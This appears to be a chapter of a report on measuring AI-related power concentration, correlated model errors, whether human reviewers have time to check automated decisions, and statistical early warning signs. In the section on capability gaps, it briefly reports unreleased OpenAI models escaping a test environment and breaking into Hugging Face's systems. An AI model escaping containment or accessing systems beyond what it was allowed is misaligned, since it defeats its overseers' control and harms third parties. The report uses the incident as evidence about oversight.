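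This reply works well for lithography but less well for AI models, since many customers can switch between them. Replaceability is therefore worth measuring directly, by comparing how long a user could operate without a supplier with how long switching to another would take. If the disability agency could process claims by hand for two weeks but would need four months to install a different tool, the supplier has leverage whatever its market share. The drills described earlier would show whether the agency could actually manage for two weeks.

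The other reply is to measure control. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for this, including measures of how often an actor's agreement is decisive. Suppose three shareholders own 49, 49 and 2 per cent of a company. Any two of them have a majority, so in a simple majority vote the one with 2 per cent has as much power as either of the others. The same reasoning applies to the decisive coalitions described earlier. Other methods trace control through chains of ownership, where an investor can control a company without owning most of it.

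Abeltino and colleagues also show why total figures can hide growing dependence. If a country that once traded with two partners now relies on one, its total trade may be unchanged even though it has become much more vulnerable.

Research on news media offers a way to check whether a concentration index is related to power. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) grouped 9,761 news sites by owner and calculated the HHI of web traffic in 77 countries. The median country's HHI was 1.30 times higher by owner than by individual site, so treating subsidiaries as independent will usually underestimate concentration. In surveys across 55 countries, journalists tended to report more pressure from owners where ownership was more concentrated, with a correlation of 0.318. This correlation is modest and doesn't show cause, but it supports the idea that the index reflects more than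 market structure.

Carragher also measured influence more directly by counting how often AI systems cite each news site in their answers. Citations were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as web traffic, depending on the system. If readers come to rely on those answers, a few outlets could gain influence without buying anything, and ownership data would not reveal it.

### An index of power

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), propose to bring these kinds of evidence together. They treat power as a relationship between two actors, in which one gets the other to act as it wishes. For each pair, the index would record several dimensions:

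- the resources the stronger actor has, such as data or money
- the means it uses, such as passing laws or funding research
- which of the other's actions it can affect
- how much it changes the likelihood of those actions
- what exerting influence costs it, and what going along costs the other

The index would cover at least academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. It is still a design and has no scores yet. Its dimensions may not share a common scale, so combining them means deciding how much each one matters.

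For example, suppose an analyst scores a cloud company 9 out of 10 for resources and 3 for means, and a regulator 3 for resources and 8 for means. If resources count for 70 per cent of the total, the company scores 7.2 and the regulator 4.5, but if they count for 30 per cent, the company scores 4.8 and the regulator 6.5. The weights can also determine whether a score rises or falls over time. If the company's resources rise by one point while a new law lowers its means by one point, its total rises by 0.4 with the first weights and falls by 0.4 with the second.

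Kim and colleagues leave the weights for later. They propose that experts from all four groups choose the indicators through a Delphi process, whose anonymous rounds should make it harder for powerful participants to dominate. Expert agreement would make the weights more legitimate, but it wouldn't make money and legal authority comparable. It would be safer to publish the dimensions separately, as the proposal also suggests, and to report a total only with the range of totals that other reasonable weights would give.

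### Capability gaps as indicators

One way to track who has abilities that nobody else can get is to measure the gap between the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A short gap limits how long a closed developer can have an ability to itself. Chips and revenue are weak evidence of who has such abilities.

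The gap between the best open and closed models is better measured in months than in points. If the best closed model scores 60 per cent on a test in January and the best open one reaches 60 per cent in July, the lag is six months. The difference in points would shrink as both approached 100 per cent, even if the open models were still six months behind. The lag should also be measured separately for the tasks that matter most, since open models could be close behind in writing but far behind in a more dangerous or valuable task.

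Counting the open models near the top of a ranking is a weaker indicator. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) noted that six of the 25 leading models on one public leaderboard in July 2025 had open-source licences. That count could stay at six even if all the open models fell from near the top of the 25 to near the bottom. A short lag between closed and open models can also make power look more widely spread than it is, because someone who downloads a large model still needs the chips to run it.

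The gap between a company's internal and released models may matter more, but outsiders can rarely see it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders learned from this that OpenAI was testing capable models, but not how far ahead of its public products they were.

A regulator could ask each developer to record when an internal model first passed a fixed set of tests and when a released model first did so. If the delay between the two grew, the company might be testing its models more carefully, or it might be keeping an advantage for itself. The regulator would also need to know who could use the internal model during the delay, and for what. A longer delay would be little cause for concern if the company used the model only for safety tests, but a much stronger warning if it used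 the model to speed up its own research or to trade on financial markets.

### Why many accurate offices can fail together

Concentration also makes correlated error more likely, meaning that different AI systems, or many users of one system, are wrong on the same cases. Suppose the disability agency has ten regional offices, and each uses a tool that is wrong on 5 per cent of claims. The table compares using ten tools with unrelated errors to using one shared model that always gives the same answer to the same claim.

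| | Ten unrelated tools | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each office | 95% | 95% |
| Average number of offices that would get a claim wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that six or more would get it wrong | about 3 in a million | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that all ten would get it wrong | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 20 |

An auditor who visits any single office will find the same accuracy in both cases. The difference appears when the shared model misjudges something unusual, such as a rare illness. If the offices used unrelated tools, one office's refusals would look odd beside the other nine offices' approvals, and someone might investigate. With the shared model, all ten offices refuse, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

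Buying a second model to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two equally accurate models always fail together. If both error rates are 5 per cent and the errors are uncorrelated, both models are wrong on 0.25 per cent of cases. With a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 1.96 per cent, nearly eight times as many.

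The value of 0.36 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family, such as different sizes of one developer's model. The average for pairs from different families was 0.26. They tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims by reading the models' internal activity rather than their written answers. In the example above, switching to a model from another family would reduce joint errors from 1.96 to 1.49 per cent. But if the new model were wrong on 8 per cent of cases instead of 5, joint errors would rise back to 1.94 per cent.

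In their data, mixing families barely helped. Two models from the same family both accepted the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for mixed pairs. With another method of reading the models' activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The models were wrong often enough that many of their errors would have coincided by chance, and differences in accuracy mattered more than differences in family. For more accurate tools, like those in the example, correlation accounts for most of the joint errors, so mixing families could help more.

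Other measurements also show that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones tended to make more similar mistakes. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An institution that buys models from two suppliers may therefore have less variety than it appears to.

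In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

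Models' confidence is not a reliable warning sign of shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answers with high confidence. The comparison used only 46 science questions and one older OpenAI model, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

The agency could measure the correlation between its tools' errors by running the same closed claims through each tool and recording which ones it gets wrong. The set would need to be large, because at an error rate of 5 per cent, 200 claims would produce only about ten errors per tool, while 2,000 would produce about 100. It should also include unusual claims, since a test of only routine ones would miss the cases most likely to cause trouble.

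Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check for shared errors that works when nobody knows the right answers. The tester gives two models a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose they do this for 6 of 100 pairs, and for another 4 pairs they both accept the false statement and reject the true one. The tester will detect the 6 but miss the 4, because each model's answers to those 4 pairs are consistent. The check therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors, and a low result doesn't show that the models are safe to rely on.

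### Monitoring AI suppliers in finance

Financial regulators have done more than most to turn these concerns into indicators. They already watch for suppliers whose failure could affect many firms, and for firms that all make the same bet, as many banks did before the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, proposes indicators to help answer four questions about AI suppliers.

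| Question | Possible indicator | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is the service critical? | A register of AI services whose failure would seriously disrupt a firm | Firms often judge this for themselves |
| Is supply concentrated? | The number of critical services that rely on one provider or closely connected ones | Links further up the supply chain are easy to miss |
| Could firms switch? | The cost and performance of competing services | Prices don't include the work of switching |
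| Could a failure spread? | The number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use outside AI services | The firms may not use the same provider |

The indicators work best together. If every bank used the same tool to summarise meetings, supply would be highly concentrated, but an outage would do little harm. If three large banks used the same model to approve payments and needed months to replace it, an outage would do more harm, even though the supplier's market share would be much smaller.

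In UK surveys of financial services, outside suppliers provided 33 per cent of AI uses in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. When firms named their model providers, the top three accounted for 44 per cent of the answers, up from 18 per cent. This share measures how often firms named a provider, not how much work they gave it. Firms rated only about 16 per cent of the uses from outside suppliers as highly important, which suggests that most of this dependence was not yet critical.

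Correlated behaviour is harder to monitor than dependence on suppliers. If many trading firms use similar models, they may all sell at once and make a fall in prices worse. The Financial Stability Board says that no direct indicator of this exists yet and that there is little evidence of AI having this effect on markets. In the meantime, it suggests counting how many firms use each widely used model or source of training data, looking for statistical links between AI adoption and price movements, and finding out how much freedom firms give their trading systems. Counting users is the most practical of these, but only if firms report the model underneath each product. Some currently describe a supplier's model as "internally developed" once they have modified it.

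Outages can also reveal dependence. The board mentions a 2024 working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. Because an outage removes the tool unexpectedly, these changes show, without a survey, how much people were using it, though not whether they were all making the same mistakes.

The board's survey of its members drew 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. In the UK, the top three model providers' share more than doubled between one survey and the next.

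## Measuring whether decisions are made too fast for human review

People can have the skill to check an AI system's decisions and the authority to change them, but not the time. To check whether they have enough time, an analyst compares how long a competent person needs to review a decision with the decision window, which is the time available to act before the decision takes effect or the chance to act is gone. If the disability agency's tool refuses a claim at 5 pm and the letter goes out at 9 the next morning, the window is 16 hours, and a caseworker who needs six minutes to check the refusal has ample time.

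But suppose the agency has 2,000 decisions to check each day and four reviewers, each with six hours for the work. Together they have 1,440 minutes, or about 43 seconds per decision. If a proper review takes six minutes, they can review only 240 decisions, or 12 per cent. Reviewing all 2,000 properly would take 34 people. With only four, the agency could still truthfully report that a person approves every decision.

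Which 12 per cent the reviewers check also matters. If 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong, a random sample of 240 will typically contain only two or three of the day's 20 errors, though it gives a fair estimate of the error rate. Checking the riskiest cases should catch more, unless the tool's own risk ratings are used and they mark its mistakes as safe. The agency could check 200 risky cases and 40 random ones.

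The six-minute figure also needs evidence. Current review times are a poor guide, because reviewers may already be hurrying. A better method is to give experienced staff files with planted errors, as described earlier, and vary the time allowed. If they catch half of the errors in two minutes, 85 per cent in six and 87 per cent in twelve, six minutes is a reasonable standard.

### Why delays grow suddenly

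An office close to its limit can look healthy. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, the office handles them one at a time, and some take longer than others. The average time from a case's arrival to its completion is then

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity and arrivals are both in cases per day. For an office that can handle 100 cases a day, this gives:

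| Arrivals per day | Average time per case | Average number of cases in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |

If an office can review 100 cases in an eight-hour day, raising daily arrivals from 80 to 95 adds just over an hour to the average time a case takes, and raising them from 95 to 99 adds more than six hours. Cases arrive unevenly, and the office needs spare capacity to catch up after a busy day. With 80 arrivals a day, it can clear 20 extra cases in about a day, but with 99 it needs about 20 days. With 105, the backlog grows by about five cases a day.

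Real offices have several staff and can pay for overtime, so the exact figures will differ. Spare capacity still gives an earlier warning than waiting time. When arrivals rise from 80 to 90, the average time increases by only 0.05 days, but spare capacity falls by half.

Staff may also respond to pressure by hurrying. If they halve the time they spend on each case, the office can handle 200 a day, and with 99 arrivals the average time from arrival to decision drops from a day to about five minutes. A manager who tracks only the backlog would think the office had improved, so managers need to look at backlog and review time together.

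### Offices flooded with AI-written submissions

Appeals and records requests used to take enough effort to write that staff could keep up with reading them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI removes this limit. Many agencies are legally required to process every submission they receive. Each person gains by submitting more, but the added volume makes everyone wait longer.

A small change in behaviour could cause long delays. If the office above receives 95 appeals a day and AI leads one person in 20 to file a second appeal, arrivals rise to 99.75 a day and the average time rises from 0.2 days to four.

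Agencies can use AI to filter submissions, but a filter strict enough to reduce the volume also rejects genuine appeals. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect some agencies to add more complicated forms or charge for faster handling, which would favour people with time and money. A shrinking queue could therefore mean that people have given up. An agency can check this by counting how many people start an appeal without finishing it, and by seeing whether poorer applicants drop out more often.

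Their case for AI-driven floods is mostly argument, since the flood of records requests in Maricopa County didn't depend on AI. Software security offers closer evidence. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how AI-assisted research has brought far more reports of possible flaws to the small team that looks after PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to group and check the reports, but a person makes every decision.

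The foundation gives no figures for staff hours or earlier years, so nobody can calculate from this how close the team was to its limit. Whittaker (2026) adds in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that reports have been rising while the number of contributors has stayed about the same.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, the same team released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Defenders had to respond in the time between learning of the flaws and attackers using them.

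The foundation's account covers the discovery and the leak. Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reports what Amazon detected. The other attack times come from *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a log of traffic to decoy servers by the security company OffSeq.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same root cause |
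| 17 October | Amazon detects an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The flaws' identification numbers start circulating online |
| 20 October, 21:57 UTC | A decoy server receives what may be an attack |
| 21 October, about 14:00 UTC | The PHP project releases the fixes |
| 21 October, 16:21 UTC | A decoy server receives the first clear attempt |

The PHP team had 71 days between Calif's report and the release. Most website owners had no head start, because at least one attacker was already trying to break in four days before the fixes came out. The attack times are measured, but they are times of attempts, because OffSeq's decoys can't be broken into. The company is less sure about the request on 20 October. The times also don't show whether the attackers used AI.

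Installing the fix took longer than releasing it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had arrived. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15 per cent, used versions that the project no longer updates. The analysis didn't test whether those servers were vulnerable, but their owners couldn't simply install the new release.

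The damage seems to have been smaller than many feared. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. But Whittaker had expected an initial wave of mass hacking and saw none. Whittaker credits the early delivery of fixes to the largest web hosts, and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026) had asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the low number of known breaches, because the alarm may have persuaded people to update sooner.

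The next window was worse for defenders. Another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October fixes, and the project was still preparing the update on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Attackers therefore had at least 27 days to study the flaw while it had no official fix.

### The Flash Crash

In financial markets, the time available for review can be too short for any person, however many reviewers a firm employs. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff from two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

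Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe. At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The seller's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed.

That rule was risky because volume can rise without any new demand. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast automated traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume reached 20,000, the program would try to sell 1,800, even though nobody new wanted to hold the contracts.

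Fast traders bought some of the contracts at first, but they could hold few more. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries, fast and slow, never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

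Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, said that the last part of the fall was a drop of 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds. According to CME Group, the final six points took five milliseconds, while a blink takes 300 to 400 milliseconds.

An automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It was designed to stop a chain reaction that can occur when orders sell automatically at a set price, pushing the price down far enough to trigger more such orders. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The market reopened with an auction, slightly above its last price, and rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

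The five-second pause was far too short for anyone to work out what had happened. Investigators released their main findings on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The pause seems to have helped by giving buyers time to place orders. More than half of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when prices began to recover, so the recovery didn't depend on the seller finishing. However, this is only one event, and CME Group had an interest in crediting its own safeguard.

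The pause also covered only one market. Some individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 pm more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices.

For the most part, the crash came from ordinary trading rules interacting badly at high speed. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In the three days before the crash, the fastest traders tended to buy in the same second as prices rose and sell as they fell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that this pattern didn't change during the crash, which suggests that the fast traders' programs, taken as a group, were working as usual. However, at least one person was breaking the law. The British trader Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel, and US authorities said that his trading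 had contributed to the crash, though how much is disputed.

### Military decisions

Exchanges record every trade, but armed forces rarely publish how long their reviews take. In 2024, the magazine *+972* quoted an unnamed Israeli intelligence officer who recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender had marked, just to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine targets independently. The officer was speaking from memory and the military was describing a rule, so neither gave a measured review time.

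An inspector could measure review times with access to logs of when an officer opened each file, what evidence they looked at and when they approved it. The inspector could then compare those times with how long trained officers need to find errors in old files. The inspector should also ask where the deadline came from. A commander could lengthen a deadline set by a daily quota of targets, but not one set by a target who is about to leave a building.

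An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which limits how long leaders have to decide in a nuclear crisis. Detecting the missile, confirming the warning and reaching the leaders all use up part of that time. Faster analysis could leave leaders more time to think, or it could lead both sides to expect an instant response. Researchers can use war games, discussed two parts later, to explore how people behave under such deadlines, but not to measure how long real leaders would have.

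### When speed helps

Slow decisions also do harm. A disabled person who waits six months for a correct decision may be worse off than one who gets it overnight from a machine. The PHP team found the first signs of trouble in 2024 but worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, because every option had drawbacks. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of resources. Calif, by contrast, reported a working attack 12 days after starting its audit. In the Flash Crash, only a machine could have stopped trading in time.

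The danger of a decision depends less on its speed than on whether someone can notice an error and reverse it before the harm becomes permanent. If a bank's software wrongly blocks a card, the customer soon finds out and can restore it with a phone call. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled the trades furthest from earlier prices. But updating PHP doesn't recover data that an intruder has already copied, and nobody can reverse an air strike. Decisions that can't be undone need competent review first, even if that slows them down.

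Many decisions fall between these cases. The disability agency can overturn a refusal, but only if the claimant appeals, and some will be too ill to do so. An analyst should therefore measure how many wrong decisions the agency reverses, and how quickly, instead of assuming that the appeals process corrects them.

### What to record

Five indicators cover most of this, and an organisation can collect them all from its own logs, sample checks and drills.

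| Indicator | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Time spent on each file, compared with the tested standard | Reviewers may leave files open while doing other work |
| Backlog | Number and age of waiting cases, alongside spare capacity | It shrinks when staff hurry or applicants give up |
| Unreviewed share | Share of decisions that take effect without a review that meets the standard | A quick approval can count as a review |
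| Time to halt | Time from the first sign of a fault to the last decision it affects, tested in a drill | Staff may know about the drill in advance |
| Time to reverse | Time from a wrong decision to its full correction | Cases that nobody appeals drop out of the average |

Averages can hide the cases that matter most, so the agency should also report the slowest tenth of reversals and the fastest tenth of reviews.

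The last two indicators show how much harm a fault could do. Suppose a faulty update makes the agency's tool wrongly refuse 5 per cent of its 2,000 daily decisions, or 100 people a day. If staff take three days to notice and another half a day to stop the tool, 350 people will be wrongly refused. To find them, the four reviewers may have to recheck all 7,000 decisions from that period. At six minutes each, this would take 29 working days and leave no time for new cases. Noticing the fault a day earlier would spare 100 people and more than eight days of rechecking, while stopping the tool instantly would spare only 50 people. The agency should therefore work first on noticing faults sooner. Even with a day's earlier notice, rechecking would take about 21 working days, and some claimants could fall behind on their rent before reviewers reached their files.

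## Looking for warning signs in data over time

Suppose the disability agency has its caseworkers decide 100 closed files a month with the tool off. They got 80 per cent right before the tool arrived, and in the ten months afterwards their monthly score ranges from 73 to 82 per cent. With only 100 files, chance alone typically shifts the score by about 4 points (one standard deviation), so a manager who looks at each month separately will see nothing unusual. A common rule is to flag only scores more than three standard deviations from the baseline, which here means a score below 68 per cent.

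### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum chart can detect a small decline that lasts. Each month, the analyst works out how far the score fell below the baseline, in standard deviations, and updates a running total:

new total = old total + shortfall − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative

The allowance of 0.5 stops ordinary noise from building up. Resetting the total to zero prevents a run of good months from hiding a later decline. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold, here 5.

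| Month | Score | Shortfall | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 77% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 76% | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 74% | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 7 | 77% | 0.75 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 73% | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 75% | 1.25 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 74% | 1.50 | 5.50 |

The alarm sounds in month 10. The total was last at zero in month 3, so the decline probably began around month 4. Scores since then have averaged 74.9 per cent.

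The allowance is usually half the shift that the analyst wants to catch quickly. Here that shift is one standard deviation, so the allowance is half a standard deviation. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. An online textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives figures for a chart with these settings that detects both rises and falls. If nothing has changed, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings. It detects a shift of one standard deviation in the average after about 10 readings, compared with about 44 for the three-standard-deviation rule. Lowering the threshold to 4 would speed up detection by about two readings, but false alarms would come about every 168 readings. A run of 465 readings covers 39 years of monthly data but less than two years of working days, so a daily chart needs a higher threshold.

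*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, applies the same idea case by case to outcomes that are either good or bad. If the agency accepts a 5 per cent error rate and wants to detect a rise to 10 per cent, each wrong decision adds log(0.10 ÷ 0.05), or 0.69, to the total. Each correct decision subtracts 0.05, so about 13 correct decisions cancel one wrong one.

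Ordinary records are often enough. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used a hospital's routine birth records from 2001 to 2004 as a baseline to monitor the health of babies born in 2005. The Japanese colonoscopy study described earlier also used CUSUM charts. Some versions require a guess at how large the change will be, and Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warn that a wrong guess can cause false alarms. The agency should also keep its baseline fixed. If it recalculated the baseline every January, the total might never reach 5 during a slow decline.

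The false alarm figures hold only if each reading is independent of the last. Often it isn't, because a bad month leaves a backlog that makes the next month worse. This carry-over causes too many false alarms on a cumulative-sum chart, so the analyst has to allow for it when setting the threshold. Growth in the carry-over can also be a warning sign, because in some systems it precedes an abrupt change.

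### How a system slows down before it tips

Before some abrupt changes, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. The system is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, pushed about by gusts of wind. If the sides are steep, the ball soon rolls back after each gust. If the valley slowly becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return and wanders further, although its average position may stay about the same. Eventually the valley disappears and the ball rolls into another one.

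The simplest equation for it is

x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

where x is the distance from the normal state and φ is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. The correlation between each reading and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals φ. When the system is steady, the variance V must satisfy V = φ²V + noise variance, so V is the noise variance divided by (1 − φ²). A disturbance shrinks by half in log 0.5 ÷ log φ steps.

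| φ | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | Half-life of a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 step |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.9 steps |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 6.6 steps |

The gusts are equally strong in every row, so variance rises only because the effects of old gusts last longer and pile up. An analyst who can't see the valley can therefore look for autocorrelation and variance rising together.

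The review office in the queue example slowed down in this way, taking longer to clear extra cases as it neared its limit. But a manager there could measure spare capacity directly. Critical slowing down is most appealing as a warning sign when nobody can measure how close a system is to its limit.

### Running the test

1. Remove the trend. If a score is falling steadily, readings early in the period will all be above its average and later ones below it, which looks like slow recovery even when the system recovers quickly.
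2. Choose a window, such as 100 readings, and move it forward through the data. A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one blurs the change.
3. Compute the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in each window. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one and around 0 if there is no trend, shows how steadily each of them rises.
4. Simulate perhaps 1,000 series of the same length in which φ and the noise stay constant, and put them through the same steps. If 200 of them show a rise as strong as the real one, the rise is weak evidence.

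The last step matters because neighbouring windows share most of their data, so their values move together and often form a smooth trend by chance. The analyst should also repeat the test with other windows and other ways of removing the trend from the original data. A signal that appears with only one combination probably comes from that choice.

### Where it has worked

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pushed a system towards a known tipping point. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews several. In one, yeast recovered more slowly as researchers reduced its density towards the level at which the population collapses. Cyanobacteria also recovered more slowly as light stress increased. In the largest experiment, researchers gradually added predatory fish to a lake and watched a neighbouring lake for comparison. They saw warning signals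 more than a year before the first lake's food web finished changing.

In each case, the researchers had frequent measurements, a comparison, and good reason to expect a tipping point before they looked for signals. Researchers have less to work with in climate records. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, describe an analysis of North Atlantic sea temperature and salinity from 1900 to 2020 that found rising autocorrelation and variance. They read this as a robust warning that a major ocean current may be close to collapse. But the current hasn't collapsed, so nobody yet knows whether the warning was right or how much lead time it gave.

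*Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (Kuehn, Martens and Romero, 2018) provides a proof of principle from social data. The researchers analysed 476 million tweets from the second half of 2009. They counted hashtags for Halloween, Thanksgiving and Christmas each hour, removed linear trends and used a 50-hour window. Variance and autocorrelation rose before all three peaks. However, everyone knew the dates in advance, and people naturally start to mention a holiday as it approaches. The researchers say they didn't test whether such signals could predict an unexpected event.

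*Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked for signals in students' mathematics practice records. Many students who gave early signals didn't drop out soon afterwards, but about 78 per cent of all those who gave them had a major change in their grades, so the paper counts most of the apparent false alarms as real shifts. That is fair if the aim is to detect instability, but less so if a school wants to know whom to help, because slowing down doesn't indicate which way the change will go.

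### Where it fails

The absence of a warning signal is poor evidence of safety. Some systems change abruptly without first becoming slower to recover from disturbances. A large enough outside shock can wreck an institution that was recovering normally the day before. Boettiger and colleagues also describe a model in which a prey population varies less, not more, as it nears collapse. Even when recovery does slow, an analyst may miss it by measuring the wrong variable. In another model they review, the signal appeared only in the number of juvenile animals, and only when the disturbances affected juveniles. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports a similar problem in systems with many variables, where stable parts can mask the slowing of an unstable one.

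Slowing can also occur without any abrupt change. The valley may become shallower and then deepen again as the system moves smoothly to a new state. Variance and autocorrelation rise while the valley becomes shallower, and Boettiger and colleagues note that this rise can look the same as one before a collapse.

A third kind of failure happens when conditions change too fast. If the valley moves sideways fast enough, the ball gets left behind, even though the sides are as steep as ever. In *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (2026), Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues simulated systems under fast-changing pressure. Autocorrelation and variance rose both in the runs that tipped and in those that didn't. Their alternative measures how badly a simplified model that includes the outside pressure reproduces the system's behaviour. It separated the two groups better,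 including in simulations of the Atlantic current. To use it, an institution would need long records of both the pressure and its own performance.

Studying only systems that collapsed also creates a bias. Imagine thousands of balls in identical valleys that never change shape. A few will escape because several gusts happened to push them the same way. Their records will show large swings and slow returns just before they escape, so a researcher who collects only those records will find "warning signals" of escapes that happened by chance. The researcher needs to run the same test on systems that survived.

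In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs of collapse in temperature records from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five hives collapsed after a mite infestation, and the other five, which beekeepers had treated, survived. The researchers scored each indicator on how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With readings every 20 minutes, average temperature scored 0.66, variance 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. With daily averages, variance and average temperature scored lower, while autocorrelation rose to 0.48.

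Ten hives are too few to estimate these scores precisely, but the pattern of warnings is also discouraging. Using average temperature and the best threshold for the daily data, the researchers got a sustained warning in all five surviving hives but in only three of the five that collapsed. Their simulations suggest that too little data is one reason. A simulated colony with a real tipping point needed about 1,600 days of data before the signals became statistically significant, and a single year of data never produced a lasting signal.

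Recent theory has focused on when to trust a warning. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) list four conditions in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*. The outside pressure must change much more slowly than the system recovers, the noise must be small, the analyst must be able to estimate stability reliably, and there must be good reason to expect the trend to continue. They test a warning by fixing a time horizon and checking how well it separates simulated runs that tip from runs that don't. A trend that fits past data very well can still fail this test.

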